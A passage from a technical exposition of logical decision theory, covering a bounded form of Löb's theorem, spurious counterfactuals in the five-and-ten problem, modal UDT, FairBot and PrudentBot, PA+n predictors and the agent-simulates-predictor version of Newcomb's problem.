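In the general version, the premise can use a proof length limit much smaller than k. The limit only has to grow faster than the length needed to check, within the system, a proof about as long as the number k written in digits. The system must write numbers efficiently, in binary for example, because otherwise writing k would use up the allowed length.

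The proof follows Löb's original argument while counting the symbols in each proof. It uses a budget g(k) that is much smaller than k but much larger than the number of digits in k, and a statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. The system can check this proof at a modest cost, so it can also prove that ψ(k) has such a proof.
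2. Together, these two proofs yield a proof of p(k). If k is large, the total is less than k symbols, so p(k) is true by the premise of the theorem.
3. Steps 1 and 2 have shown that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This is exactly what ψ(k) says. The system has therefore proved ψ(k) for all large k at once, and the length of this general proof does not depend on k.
4. To obtain ψ(k) for a particular k, one adds a line that names k, which takes about as many symbols as k has digits. For large k, the result fits within g(k) symbols. So ψ(k) has a proof that short, and p(k) follows.

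Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, state the conclusion as a bound on proof length. For every k above some threshold, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, so an agent's search with limit k will find it. Critch estimated, without proof, that the work of checking a proof inside the system grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove, for a concrete version of PA, that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This weaker bound suffices because the argument only checks proofs that are far shorter than k. They verified their work with the proof assistant Lean, and this bound took up 96,000 of about 159,000 lines.

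The theorem applies directly to Demski and Garrabrant's agent. Let k be the agent's limit on proof length, in symbols, and let p(k) be "A()=5 implies U()=5, and A()=10 implies U()=0". For every k, PA can prove that a proof of p(k) within the limit would lead the agent to take the $5 and so make p(k) true. The agent therefore takes the $5 whenever k is above some threshold. The theorem doesn't give the threshold, so a designer cannot use it to choose a safe limit.

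Duclaux and colleagues found a similar failure in a published example. The program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and defects if it can prove, within k symbols, that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and two co-authors had stated in 2022 that it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, but if k is large enough, it defects against every opponent. A proof that the program defects would make "I cooperate" a false premise, and a false premise implies anything, including the opponent's defection. The program would therefore find a proof of that implication and defect. The bounded theorem implies that a proof that the program defects does exist, whatever the opponent does.

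The theorem can also help an agent, because programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other can do so with a finite search. In Critch's main example, two copies of such a program meet, each searching only proofs of up to k symbols. Both find the proof and cooperate if k is large, but they find nothing and defect if k is small. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the outcome wrong at first.

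Proving that a proof search fails is harder than proving that it succeeds, because success can be shown by producing the proof it finds, while failure requires an argument that no such proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. In a sound system the search fails, so the program defects. But if the system could prove this failure within k symbols, the program would find a proof that it defects and would cooperate. The proof that the search fails must therefore be longer than k symbols.

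A length limit changes the protection that Gödel's theorem gives an agent. Although PA cannot prove its own consistency, it can prove for any given number n that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many to check. An onlooker's prediction of the agent's choice can therefore be turned into a PA proof, which the agent's search misses only because the proof is too long. Duclaux and colleagues cite a lower bound of n to some fixed positive power on the length of these limited consistency proofs, and say that it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

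### Trusting the shortest proof

An agent could compare the lengths of different proofs instead of imposing a fixed limit. A reader of the 2011 post proposed calling "P implies Q" silly if the system has a proof of "not P", or of Q, that is shorter than its shortest proof of "P implies Q". This test captures one feature of the five-and-ten problem. One can prove that taking the $10 note yields 10 by reading a few lines of the world program, while the obvious way to prove that it yields 0 is to show first that the agent doesn't take it.

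Slepnev replied that this idea had already come up on a decision theory mailing list, and that he could defeat it by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. For example, suppose the system requires a million blank symbols in any proof that ends in a statement of the form "A()=10 implies U()=*u*". It still proves the same statements as before. Now take an agent that keeps the $5 unless an implication that passes the test assigns taking the $10 a utility above 5.

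If the system had a proof of "A()=5" somewhat shorter than a million symbols, it would also have a short proof of "A()≠10". Every implication about the $10 note, including the correct one, would then fail the test, so the agent would take the $5. A short enough proof of "A()=5" would therefore make "A()=5" true, and the bounded form of Löb's theorem provides such a proof if there are enough blanks.

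Demski and Garrabrant's harder-to-predict universe has the same effect without any change to the formal system, because it lengthens only the natural proof. A proof's length depends on how hard the statement is to derive, which has no fixed connection with whether the statement correctly describes what an action leads to. Slepnev concluded that any guarantee of good behaviour under such a test would have to rely on the fine details of the order in which the agent enumerates proofs, and he added that nobody knew how to reason formally about those details.

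### Asking what follows from a proof

In 2012, Nesov proposed replacing the implication "if A()=*a*, then U()=*u*" with "if 'A()=*a*' is provable, then U()=*u*", or □(A()=*a*) → U()=*u*. A proof that the agent takes the $5 refutes the old premise, "A()=10", but refuting the new premise would require a proof that "A()=10" has no proof. PA can never prove this, so spurious implications can't arise this way.

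The new implication is not enough on its own, however. In the five-and-ten problem, U() returns 10 exactly when A() does. The statement □(A()=10) → U()=10 is therefore equivalent to □(A()=10) → A()=10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves this only if it proves A()=10. The same applies to the $5 note, so if PA is sound, the agent can evaluate at most one of the two notes. If the agent were designed to do whatever it proves it will do, PA would prove both implications and, by Löb's theorem, both actions. A reader of Nesov's proposal raised this worry.

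Nesov's answer was that the system should prove something other than the action. He introduced a new symbol B, which has no meaning apart from its effect on the agent. The agent takes action 1 if the system proves B and action 2 if it proves "not B". The choice then takes place inside the formal system, and the agent merely carries it out. Since whoever controls the proofs can overrule the agent's preferences anyway, Nesov thought that the preferences might as well be part of the axioms. For every statement S and utility *u*, he added what he called a moral axiom:

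[(□S → U()=*u*) and U()≤*u*] → S

In words, if proving S would lead to a utility of *u*, and no higher utility occurs, then S is true. Suppose action 1 yields 10, action 2 yields 5, and the system can prove that U() never exceeds 10. If B is provable, the agent takes action 1 and U() returns 10. The axiom for B therefore applies, so the system proves B and the agent takes action 1.

The formal system does not need a designated agent. Several agents could respond to its theorems, and one theorem could settle all their strategies. But Nesov already saw two difficulties with this method. First, it works only if the system can prove that an option achieves the highest possible utility. Second, once the system proves that U() returns this utility, "□S → U()=*u*" is true for every S, which triggers all the other axioms.

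Dai's coordination game, in which two copies of an agent must choose different actions, shows why this matters. Each copy has its own symbol, and its action depends on whether the system proves or refutes that symbol. The copies win if the system proves one symbol and refutes the other. The axioms support both ways of doing this, but the two solutions contradict each other. The system then cannot determine what proving either solution would lead to, so it is unclear whether it would prove either one.

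### How the moral axioms collapse

A more serious problem is that the axioms are inconsistent, as Stuart Armstrong showed in the comments. Let C be the false statement 0=1, and let *v* be an upper bound on U() that is easy to prove.

| Step | What the system proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [(□C → U()=*v*) and U()≤*v*] → C | The moral axiom for C |
| 2 | (□C → U()=*v*) → C | U()≤*v* is provable |
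| 3 | If C is not provable, then C | A false premise makes "□C → U()=*v*" true, and step 2 gives C |
| 4 | □C | C is false, so by step 3 it must be provable |
| 5 | □S, for every S | Anything follows from 0=1 |
| 6 | U()=*u* → S, for every S and *u* | By step 5, the premise □S in the moral axiom for S holds |
| 7 | S, for every S | U() has finitely many possible values, and step 6 covers each of them |

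By step 4, the system has proved that it is inconsistent, and by step 7 it actually is. The cause is again a material conditional with a false premise. Nesov had changed the premise from "the agent takes this action" to "this statement is provable", but the new premise can also be false, since a consistent system does not prove 0=1. Nesov accepted the proof and noted that the axiom for C is equivalent to "C is provable and U() is not *v*", which no sensible theory should contain.

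He first considered leaving out the axioms for statements that are easy to refute. Armstrong suggested turning the axiom into a rule of inference: once the system has proved both "□S → U()=*u*" and "U()≤*u*", it may add S. This blocks step 3, which applies the axiom under an unproved assumption. Armstrong was not confident that the repair would work, and a short calculation, not part of the published exchange, shows that it doesn't. In Nesov's example, a system that proves 0=1 also proves B. The agent then takes action 1, and U() returns 10. The system can prove this chain, so it proves "□(0=1) → U()=10", and the new rule lets it add 0=1.

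Another reader asked whether the axioms could apply only to symbols without content, such as B. This stops both arguments, but more has to go:

- **The axiom for "not B".** After proving B, the system proves that U() returns 10. It then proves "□(not B) → U()=10", and so "not B".
- **The decision rule for "not B".** The agent cannot take both actions, so the two decision rules together imply that the system never proves both B and "not B". The system would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Action 2 has to become a default instead.
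- **Axioms for lower utilities.** Suppose action 1 yields 5 and the default yields 10. If B is provable, the agent takes action 1 and U() returns 5, so the axiom with *u*=5 gives B. The system has thus proved □B → B. By Löb's theorem it proves B, and the agent takes the worse action.

The remaining version of the agent leaves its default only if doing so provably achieves the highest possible utility. It needs to know this utility in advance, and best-first search can already do as much. One commenter thought that relevance logics, which require a connection between the premise and conclusion of an implication, were designed for this kind of problem. Nesov preferred to keep the standard rules of inference if possible, and nobody in the discussion worked out a version with a different logic.

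### Other programs in the agent's place

Benson-Tilsen mentions an alternative for simple worlds that avoids the problem by using an implication with a true premise. For each policy π, the agent looks for a proof that if π returns *a*, then the world with π in the agent's place yields *u*. If π does return *a*, a sound system proves only the correct utility, even if it has also proved that A() returns something else.

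Readers of the 2010 post had proposed much the same thing. One suggested that the agent write a series of programs, the first always returning 1, the second always returning 2, and so on, then run the world with each and copy the most successful. Slepnev conceded that his proof search adds little to this method if it is obvious where the world calls the agent. He also pointed out that designers can see where the agent ends and the world begins, even if the agent cannot, so they can compare designs by placing each one in the same world and checking what it earns.

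Substitution misses copies of the agent that are written differently, such as a predictor's program that has different code but always gives the same answer. A commenter on the 2011 post proposed that the agent could also replace every program it can prove equal to A(). Slepnev noted under the same post that if S proves a scrambled world program equivalent to a clear one, the agent can work with the clear one.

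But a strong proof system can prove too many programs equal to the agent. If it proves "A()=1", then every program that provably returns 1 is provably equal to A(), including a thermostat controller unrelated to the agent. An agent that treated all these programs as copies of itself would conclude that its choice controls the temperature. To find only its real copies, it must again avoid proving its own action first.

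### Logics without Löb's theorem

A more radical approach is to reason in a logic where Löb's theorem fails. The two logics in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* avoid the theorem by dropping the premise that □P implies □□P, which for beliefs means that whoever believes P also believes that they believe it. One logic replaces this premise with the weaker requirement that an agent believes P only if its beliefs leave open that it knows P. The other requires the agent's knowledge to leave this open. The paper describes a model in which an agent believes "if I believe P, then P" without believing P, which Löb's theorem would rule out.

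An agent that searches for proofs cannot easily give up the premise that whenever PA proves P, PA also proves that P is provable. This is a fact about formal systems, and it holds because a program can check any proof in PA. The 96,000 lines of Lean establish a bounded version of it for a concrete system. An agent could leave this fact out of its reasoning, but it would then know less about what its own and other agents' proof searches will find. Programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other rely on such knowledge. The paper leaves open whether agents that use its logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

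Giving up the premise does not make self-reference safe either. Both logics still assume that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. These assumptions lead to a contradiction if the logic allows a sentence G that means "the agent does not know G". If the agent knew G, then G would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know G. But this argument proves G, so G is a theorem and the agent does know it. This contradiction, called the knower paradox, does not depend on the premise that the logics drop, so avoiding it would require excluding sentences like G or giving up another assumption. The paper considers giving up the assumption that knowledge is true, but leaves this for later work on the grounds that it conflicts with the whole history of Western philosophy.

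Even without these problems, the logics would block only one way of deriving a spurious implication. They keep the material conditional and the principle that an agent knows the consequences of what it knows. So if the agent learned some other way that it will not take the $10 note, such as by following its own program step by step, it would still know that taking the note implies a utility of 0.

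## Systems too weak to evaluate the options

Most of the remedies so far try to stop an agent from proving too much, but an agent can also prove too little. One action may be better than the others even though the agent's system cannot prove what that action yields. The simplest cases involve facts about provability, and there is a logic for working out exactly what an agent does in them.

### Calculating with boxes

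According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Kurt Gödel briefly mentioned in 1933 that "it is provable that" can be treated as a modal operator, like "necessarily". Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL), in which Slepnev rewrote his agent, grew out of this idea. GL consists of ordinary propositional logic plus this operator, written as a box, and its variables stand for arbitrary statements of arithmetic. According to Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic*, GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every statement that results from filling in the variables. Since Löb's theorem holds in PA, it also holds in GL.

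The box stands for the standard way of writing "PA proves" in arithmetic. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) stresses that whether Gödel's second theorem holds depends heavily on how one expresses provability and consistency.

A formula without variables is either true or false, and we can find out which by starting from the worst case and working upwards. At level 0, PA is inconsistent, so it proves everything and every formula □P is true. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and □P is true if P is true at level 0. In general, at level n, PA+n is the first inconsistent system in the series, and □P is true if P is true at all lower levels. The value of any formula stops changing after finitely many levels. In reality, every PA+n is consistent, so the final value is correct.

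PA proves the formulas that are true at every level, and PA+n proves those true at level n and above. For example, "PA is consistent" is false at level 0 and true from level 1 onwards, so it is a true statement that PA+1 proves and PA does not.

Modal UDT is a best-first search written in this logic, with a default action in case the search finds nothing:

```
def A():
    for each utility u, from the highest down:
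        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u": return a
    return the first action
```

The agent and the world are defined in terms of each other, but these definitions have a solution because the agent refers to the world only inside boxes. According to the primer, this solution is unique up to provable equivalence, so the agent's choice is always well defined. Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula can take a very long time, but Fallenstein also wrote a program that computes modal UDT's choice in polynomial time.

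### A cheque that pays if PA is consistent

The version of Troll Bridge without the troll, from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, makes a convenient first run. One can think of its two actions as accepting a cheque or accepting cash:

```
def U():
    if A() == cash: return 5
    if PA is consistent: return 10     # the cheque
    return 0
```

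PA is consistent, so the cheque is worth 10. Suppose the agent asks about the cheque before the cash at each utility, and starts with a utility of 20, which this world never pays. Its choice at each level is as follows:

| Level | First question with the answer yes | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: PA is inconsistent | Does the cheque provably yield 20? | Cheque | 0 |
| 1: PA is consistent, PA+1 is not | Does the cash provably yield 20? | Cash | 5 |
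| 2 and above: PA+1 is consistent | Does the cash provably yield 5? | Cash | 5 |

At level 0, the answer to every question is yes, so the agent takes the cheque at once and gets nothing. That outcome rules out a proof that the cheque yields 20 from level 1 onwards. The agent then asks whether the cash yields 20. At level 1 the answer is yes, because the agent does not take the cash at level 0, so the implication that taking it yields 20 is vacuously true there. From level 2, the answer is no. The agent next asks whether the cheque provably yields 10, and the answer is again no, because the cheque yields 0 at level 0. The agent continues down the list and ends up taking the cash, which gives it half of what it could have had.

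By the time the agent reaches the third question, it has received two answers of no. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, so a single no shows that PA is consistent and that the cheque is good. An onlooker who saw the answers would conclude this immediately, but the agent cannot, because its third question is about what PA proves, and PA never proves that a search through its own theorems failed.

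The failure in this world depends on the order in which the agent asks its questions. If it asks about the cash first, it takes the cash at level 0, the cheque never yields 0 when the agent takes it, and the agent gets 10, but only by luck. If the cheque instead pays 10 if PA+1 is consistent and nothing otherwise, the PA agent fails in both orders.

### Searching in PA+1, PA+2 and so on

One repair is to strengthen the system after each failed search, so that the nth search uses PA+n instead of PA. Jessica Taylor examines the resulting agent, which she calls escalating modal UDT, in *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*. Later searches can then use the consistency of every system searched earlier.

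With the original cheque, the agent first checks whether PA+1 proves that the cheque yields 20, and then whether PA+2 proves that the cash yields 20. Neither does, because both systems are sound and so cannot prove a false statement about the action that the agent would then take. The agent next checks whether PA+3 proves that the cheque yields 10. It does, because PA+3 proves that PA is consistent, so the agent takes the cheque.

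*The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis* points out that PA does not even prove the conditional "if PA is consistent, then PA+1 is consistent". An agent that had learned that PA is consistent would still need more information to trust a search in PA+1.

Using PA+1 in every search would have been enough for the original cheque. But any fixed system has the same difficulty one step higher. If the agent always searches in PA+1 and the cheque pays only if PA+1 is consistent, the agent again fails to prove what the cheque yields. Escalation handles this case because its third search uses PA+3. But escalation is also limited, because an agent with few actions and few possible utilities runs only a few searches and never reaches a very strong system.

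### An agent that needs two systems

A program for the Prisoner's Dilemma shows the same need in a different setting. FairBot, the program from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that cooperates whenever PA proves that its opponent does, never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Its weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everybody and which it could have exploited at no risk. The paper's improved version, PrudentBot, adds a second check:

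```
def PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "X defects against DefectBot":
        return cooperate
    return defect
```

DefectBot always defects. The second check is there to find out whether the opponent would punish defection.

| Opponent | PA proves that it cooperates with PrudentBot | PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot | PrudentBot |
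|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | Defects |
| DefectBot | No | Yes | Defects |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperates |

The last row requires PA+1. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 proves that PA is consistent and therefore that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PA also proves that PA+1 has this proof, so it proves that PrudentBot passes the second check when it plays itself. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with itself if PA proves that it does. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

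If both checks used PA, the second one would fail and PrudentBot would defect against its own copy. Using PA+1 for both would not help, because proving that this version defects against DefectBot requires showing that PA+1 cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, and that takes PA+2. The second check must use a stronger system than the first, however strong the first is. The paper adds that using a much stronger system in the second check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents and leaves it just as safe, because it still cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent does too.

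FairBot is much less sensitive to its choice of system. Two copies still cooperate when one searches in PA+1 and the other in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, even though these systems contradict each other. The argument from Löb's theorem needs only that both systems contain PA. PrudentBot needs a stronger system because one of its checks must confirm that a search fails, which PA alone cannot do.

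### Fair problems and the axioms that solve them

These examples suggest that an agent with the right extra axioms would do well. Fallenstein proved this in 2014 for modal UDT on a large class of problems. The theorem relies on an exact definition of a fair problem.

In Fallenstein's setting, a decision problem is a world with an empty slot for an agent, and a decision theory is an agent with an empty slot for a world. Each has a finite list of actions and a finite ranking of outcomes. As before, the decision theory may refer to the world only inside boxes. A problem is fair, or "provably extensional", if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

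Most fair problems are easy to recognise. A problem is fair if the world runs the agent but never checks what is provable about it. The cheque problem is fair because its payoff depends on whether PA is consistent, but not on whether PA proves anything about the agent.

A world is not fair if it pays for action 1 only when PA proves that the agent takes it. Suppose one agent always takes action 1, and another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. PA is consistent, so both take action 1. But PA proves this only for the first agent, so the world pays only the first. Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem, where the $10 note is worthless if PA proves that the agent leaves it, is not fair for the same reason.

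In a fair problem, each action has the same outcome no matter which agent takes it. Let φ be the statement that lists these outcomes, such as "the cheque yields 10 and the cash yields 5".

By Fallenstein's theorem, for every provably extensional problem there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem when it searches for proofs in PA+φ.

PA+φ proves that the best action leads to the best outcome, so the search stops at that question if it has not stopped earlier. Suppose it stops earlier, at a proof that some other action leads to an outcome at least as good. The agent then takes that action, which makes the premise of the proved implication true. The implication itself is true because PA is sound and φ is true, so the agent gets the outcome it describes. That outcome cannot be better than the best one available, so it must be equally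 good, and the agent loses nothing by stopping early.

The second part of the proof shows why φ has to be true. If the agent had a false list of outcomes as an axiom, it could stop after proving that an action leads to an outcome it does not produce.

The theorem may seem too easy, since φ gives the agent the answer. Two later versions are more informative. Christiano suggested comparing modal UDT with a rival decision theory. In this version, the agent's system only needs to prove which action the rival takes on a fair problem and what result the rival gets. By fairness, the agent would get the same result from the same action, and its system can prove this. The search therefore stops at that result or a better one, so modal UDT does at least as well as the rival.

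Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that no special axioms are necessary. For every fair problem, there is a number N such that modal UDT is optimal if it searches in PA+n for any n ≥ N. This is because the statement φ contains no variables, so its value stops changing at some level, and PA+n proves it if n is at least that high. N is never larger than the depth to which boxes are nested in the world's description. "PA is consistent" has a single box, so PA+1 solves the original cheque problem. "PA+1 is consistent" has one box inside another, so PA+2 solves the version that depends on it.

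On fair problems, a sound proof system cannot be too strong for an agent that searches best-first. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares also proved a version of this result for agents that search only proofs of limited length, but that version is more complicated and was unpublished when the modal result appeared.

### A fair problem for every agent to fail

The theorem guarantees that each problem has a strong enough proof system, but no single system is strong enough for all of them. The LessWrong user drnickbone argued informally that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, and Fallenstein later turned the argument into a theorem about modal decision theories.

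Let T be any such theory with at least two actions and two outcomes. Its "evil" problem works like this:

```
def U():
    b = the action that T takes in this problem
    if A() == b: return second-best outcome
    return best outcome
```

The world refers to itself in the first line, but T refers to the world only inside boxes, so the definition has a unique solution. T always gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that ignores the world and always takes some other action gets the best one. The problem is still fair by the definition above, because once T is fixed, *b* is a fixed action and the payoff depends only on whether the agent in the slot takes it.

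Suppose T is modal UDT with PA, two actions and two outcomes. Whatever T does, it gets the worse outcome. From level 2 onwards, T cannot prove that either action is good. The next result on its list is that action 1 is bad, so it takes action 1 when it finds a proof of this. PA+2 proves all of this, so modal UDT with PA+2 takes action 2 and gets the better outcome. But modal UDT with PA+2 has its own evil problem, and solving that requires a still stronger system.

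A commenter on Fallenstein's post doubted that such examples count against UDT. An agent that reasons its way to the better outcome has to work out what T does, so it must think for longer than T, and it is no surprise that it does better. T could do just as well if somebody told it what the other agent decides. This is a good defence of UDT as a way of using what one can prove, but it doesn't restore a guarantee for any particular agent. An agent has to search in some system, and it can't use the theorem to find out whether that system is strong enough for its world.

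### Worlds that ask what is provable

Outside the fair problems, more axioms may not help at all. Patrick LaVictoire worked out a small example with Herreshoff. There are two worlds, each with actions *a* and *b*. The agent wins in the first world if PA proves that it takes *a*, and in the second if PA proves that it takes *b*. An agent that always takes *a* wins in the first world, and one that always takes *b* wins in the second, but no modal decision theory wins in both.

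If PA is inconsistent, the answer to every question about provability is yes, so a theory whose only information about the world comes from the answers to such questions takes the same action in both worlds. PA can prove this. If PA also proved that the theory takes *a* in the first world and *b* in the second, it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* asks whether the conflict remains if the two worlds use PA+100 instead. The commenter concludes that it does not, and that an agent can win in both worlds by taking one action if its search succeeds and another if it fails. This seems mistaken for modal decision theories as Fallenstein defines them. The following argument is not part of the published discussion.

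There is a model of PA+100 in which PA+100 is inconsistent. In this model, PA+100 "proves" everything, so both worlds pay. PA can check the contradiction, so it is also provable in the model that both worlds pay. Every query the decision theory can make about its payoff therefore has the same answer in both worlds, so it takes the same action in both. All the axioms of PA+100 are true in this model, so PA+100 cannot prove that the decision theory takes *a* in one world and *b* in the other. The same argument works with any number in place of 100.

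### PA+100 as a predictor

LaVictoire had also conjectured that a strong enough predictor would get along well with escalating modal UDT. Let PA+m be a system above all those in which the agent searches. The world's payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and of which actions PA+m proves that the agent takes. The conjecture has two parts:

1. The predictor is correct. If the agent takes an action, PA+m proves that it does.
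2. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff, on the assumption that the predictor is correct.

The first part is plausible because PA+m proves the consistency of every system that the agent uses, and the agent's searches seem to contain nothing else that a predictor would need to know. Taylor showed that both parts are false. Her first counterexample uses PA+100, which is far above anything the agent uses, and pays 10 for surprising the predictor:

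```
def U():
    if A() == b: return 5
    if PA+100 proves "A()=b": return 10
    return 0
```

The agent asks four questions:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does *a* provably yield 10? | No | The agent would then take *a*, and PA+100 would have proved the falsehood that it takes *b* |
| Does *b* provably yield 10? | No | The agent would then take *b*, which yields 5 |
| Does *a* provably yield 5? | No | The agent would then take *a*, which yields 10 or 0 |
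| Does *b* provably yield 5? | Yes | The code for *b* says so |

The agent takes *b*. To show that PA+100 does not prove this, Taylor considers a model of PA+100 in which PA+100 is inconsistent. In this model, PA proves that PA+100 is inconsistent, and therefore that PA+100 proves "A()=b". It follows that *a* provably yields 10, so the answer to the agent's first question is yes and the agent takes *a*. Since this happens in a model of PA+100, PA+100 does not prove that the agent takes *b*.

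The agent never searches above PA+4, yet a predictor with PA+100 cannot tell what it will do. One of the agent's questions is about a world that refers to PA+100, so the answer depends on whether PA+100 is consistent, which the predictor cannot prove about itself. A calculation by levels, which is not in Taylor's post, gives the exact requirement. The agent takes *a* at every level up to 101 and *b* from level 102 onwards, so PA+102 is the first system in the series that predicts it. But putting PA+102 into the world's code raises the threshold to PA+104. A stronger system is a better predictor of a given agent in a given world, but the predictor is part of the world, so strengthening it also changes what it has to predict.

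The second counterexample swaps the payoffs of 10 and 0, so that *a* yields 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes *b*. An agent that always takes *a* gets 10, because PA+100 proves that it takes *a* and, being consistent, does not also prove that it takes *b*. Escalating modal UDT first checks whether PA+1 proves that *a* yields 10. Such a proof would have to show that PA+100 fails to prove something, and therefore that PA+100 is consistent, which PA+1 is far too weak to prove. The next two checks fail as before, and the agent takes *b* and gets 5.

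In this world, the predictor is correct. PA+4 already proves that the agent takes *b*, so PA+100 does too. The second part of the conjecture fails, because *a* is the better action for an agent whose action the predictor foresees. The agent's systems are too weak for a world that refers to PA+100, and four questions do not strengthen them enough. An agent that used PA+101 in all of its searches would prove that *a* yields 10 and take it.

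Taylor suggests that a predictor could always be right about modal UDT by using PA with every true Π₁ statement added as an axiom. A Π₁ statement has the form "no number has property P", where a program can check any given number for P. One example is "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA+100", which means that PA+100 is consistent. The enlarged system has the corresponding statement for every PA+n as an axiom, so it has no models in which some PA+n is inconsistent. But no program can list the true Π₁ statements, so such a predictor would need its own oracle.

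## A predictor that the agent can simulate

Escalating modal UDT misses the better action because its searches are too weak for its world. An agent can also lose money because its search goes too far, as happens in the version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's guess before it acts, and it gets $1,000, while a program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000.

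### Drescher's problem

Gary Drescher proposed the problem in April 2010 on a private mailing list about decision theory. He had distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dai and others were discussing. In one of Dai's examples, two updateless agents play a single round. The first must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, and the second has vastly more time. While the second agent works out what would follow from each of its moves, it is likely to simulate the first agent and thereby prove which move the first agent makes. It then treats that move as settled and defects, because defecting does better against either move. If the first agent can foresee this, it has no reason to cooperate.

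Drescher turned the weaker player into a predictor. This predictor cannot run the agent, which computes for far too long, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent, however, can run the predictor step by step. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns its guess.
2. Once the agent has proved what the guess is, the content of the opaque box no longer seems to depend on its choice. Taking both boxes adds $1,000, so it takes both.
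3. The predictor can foresee steps 1 and 2 without simulating anything. It only has to know that it faces an updateless agent with a great deal of computing power. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,000.

Slepnev posted the problem on LessWrong in May 2011, in *Example decision theory problem*. One reader objected that the predictor seems both accurate and inaccurate, because it foresees the agent's choice but returns the same guess whatever the agent does. But the guess is correct in the only run that takes place, and the agent assumes that the guess would have been the same if the agent had acted differently. Causal decision theory makes the same assumption about the contents of every closed box. The proof-searching agent was meant to avoid this assumption by proving a connection between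 its action and the guess.

Slepnev also gave a formal version. The agent checks all proofs of up to M symbols and takes the action with the highest proved utility. The predictor checks all proofs of up to N symbols, where N is much smaller than M, and fills the box according to what it proves about the agent. The predictor's system has an extra axiom that the agent's system is consistent.

M is large enough for the agent to write out the predictor's entire run. The agent therefore proves that the opaque box holds X dollars, where X is either 0 or 1,000,000, and that one-boxing yields X and two-boxing yields X + 1,000. The predictor can prove all this without knowing X. It must also rule out the agent finding a proof that one-boxing yields a higher utility. If the agent acted on such a proof, its system could also prove that it took one box and got only X. The system would then be inconsistent,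 which the extra axiom rules out. So the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes. This proof is short because it describes the two searches without carrying them out.

### Stronger axioms against a longer search

Another reader of *Example decision theory problem* noticed that the problem doesn't specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof about the agent. In 2015, LaVictoire published two fully specified cases, in which one program has the stronger axioms and the other has the longer search. Both use this world, where the predictor returns 1 if it expects the agent to take one box:

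```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    clear  = 1000 if A() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + clear

def predictor():
    look for a proof of "A()=1" or of "A()=2"
    return the action in the first one found, or 2 if there is none

def A():
    for u in (1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0):
        for a in (1, 2):
            if there is a proof of "A()=a implies U()=u": return a
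    return 2
```

The cases differ only in which proofs each program searches. Both rely on a lemma about ordinary programs with a limited running time.

**Lemma.** Let F() be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that F() halts within a certain number of steps. Then ZFC has a short proof that F()=1 if and only if PA proves "F()=1", and likewise for 2.

One direction holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound, so if PA proves "F()=1", then F() returns 1. For the other direction, if F() returns 1, a step-by-step record of its run is a PA proof of "F()=1".

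LaVictoire estimated that the record's length grows in proportion to the number of steps, but a commenter pointed out that each line may have to describe the program's whole memory, which also grows, so the length probably grows at least as the square of the number of steps. The lemma holds even if the record is enormous, because a single ZFC proof shows that every run that halts has such a record. Applying this result to a particular run only requires naming the program and its time limit, which takes few symbols.

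#### Agent trusts predictor

In the first case, the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, and the predictor searches all PA proofs. The agent can't simulate the predictor, whose search may have to go on until it reaches a record of the agent's entire run. But the lemma applies to the agent, so ZFC has a short proof that the guess will match the action. It follows that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 and two-boxing yields 1,000. If N is large enough for these proofs, the agent decides at its third question:

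| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does one-boxing provably yield 1,001,000? | No | The agent would then take one box and get 1,000,000 |
| Does two-boxing provably yield 1,001,000? | No | The agent would then take both, and the predictor would have left the box empty |
| Does one-boxing provably yield 1,000,000? | Yes | By the lemma, the predictor foresees one-boxing |

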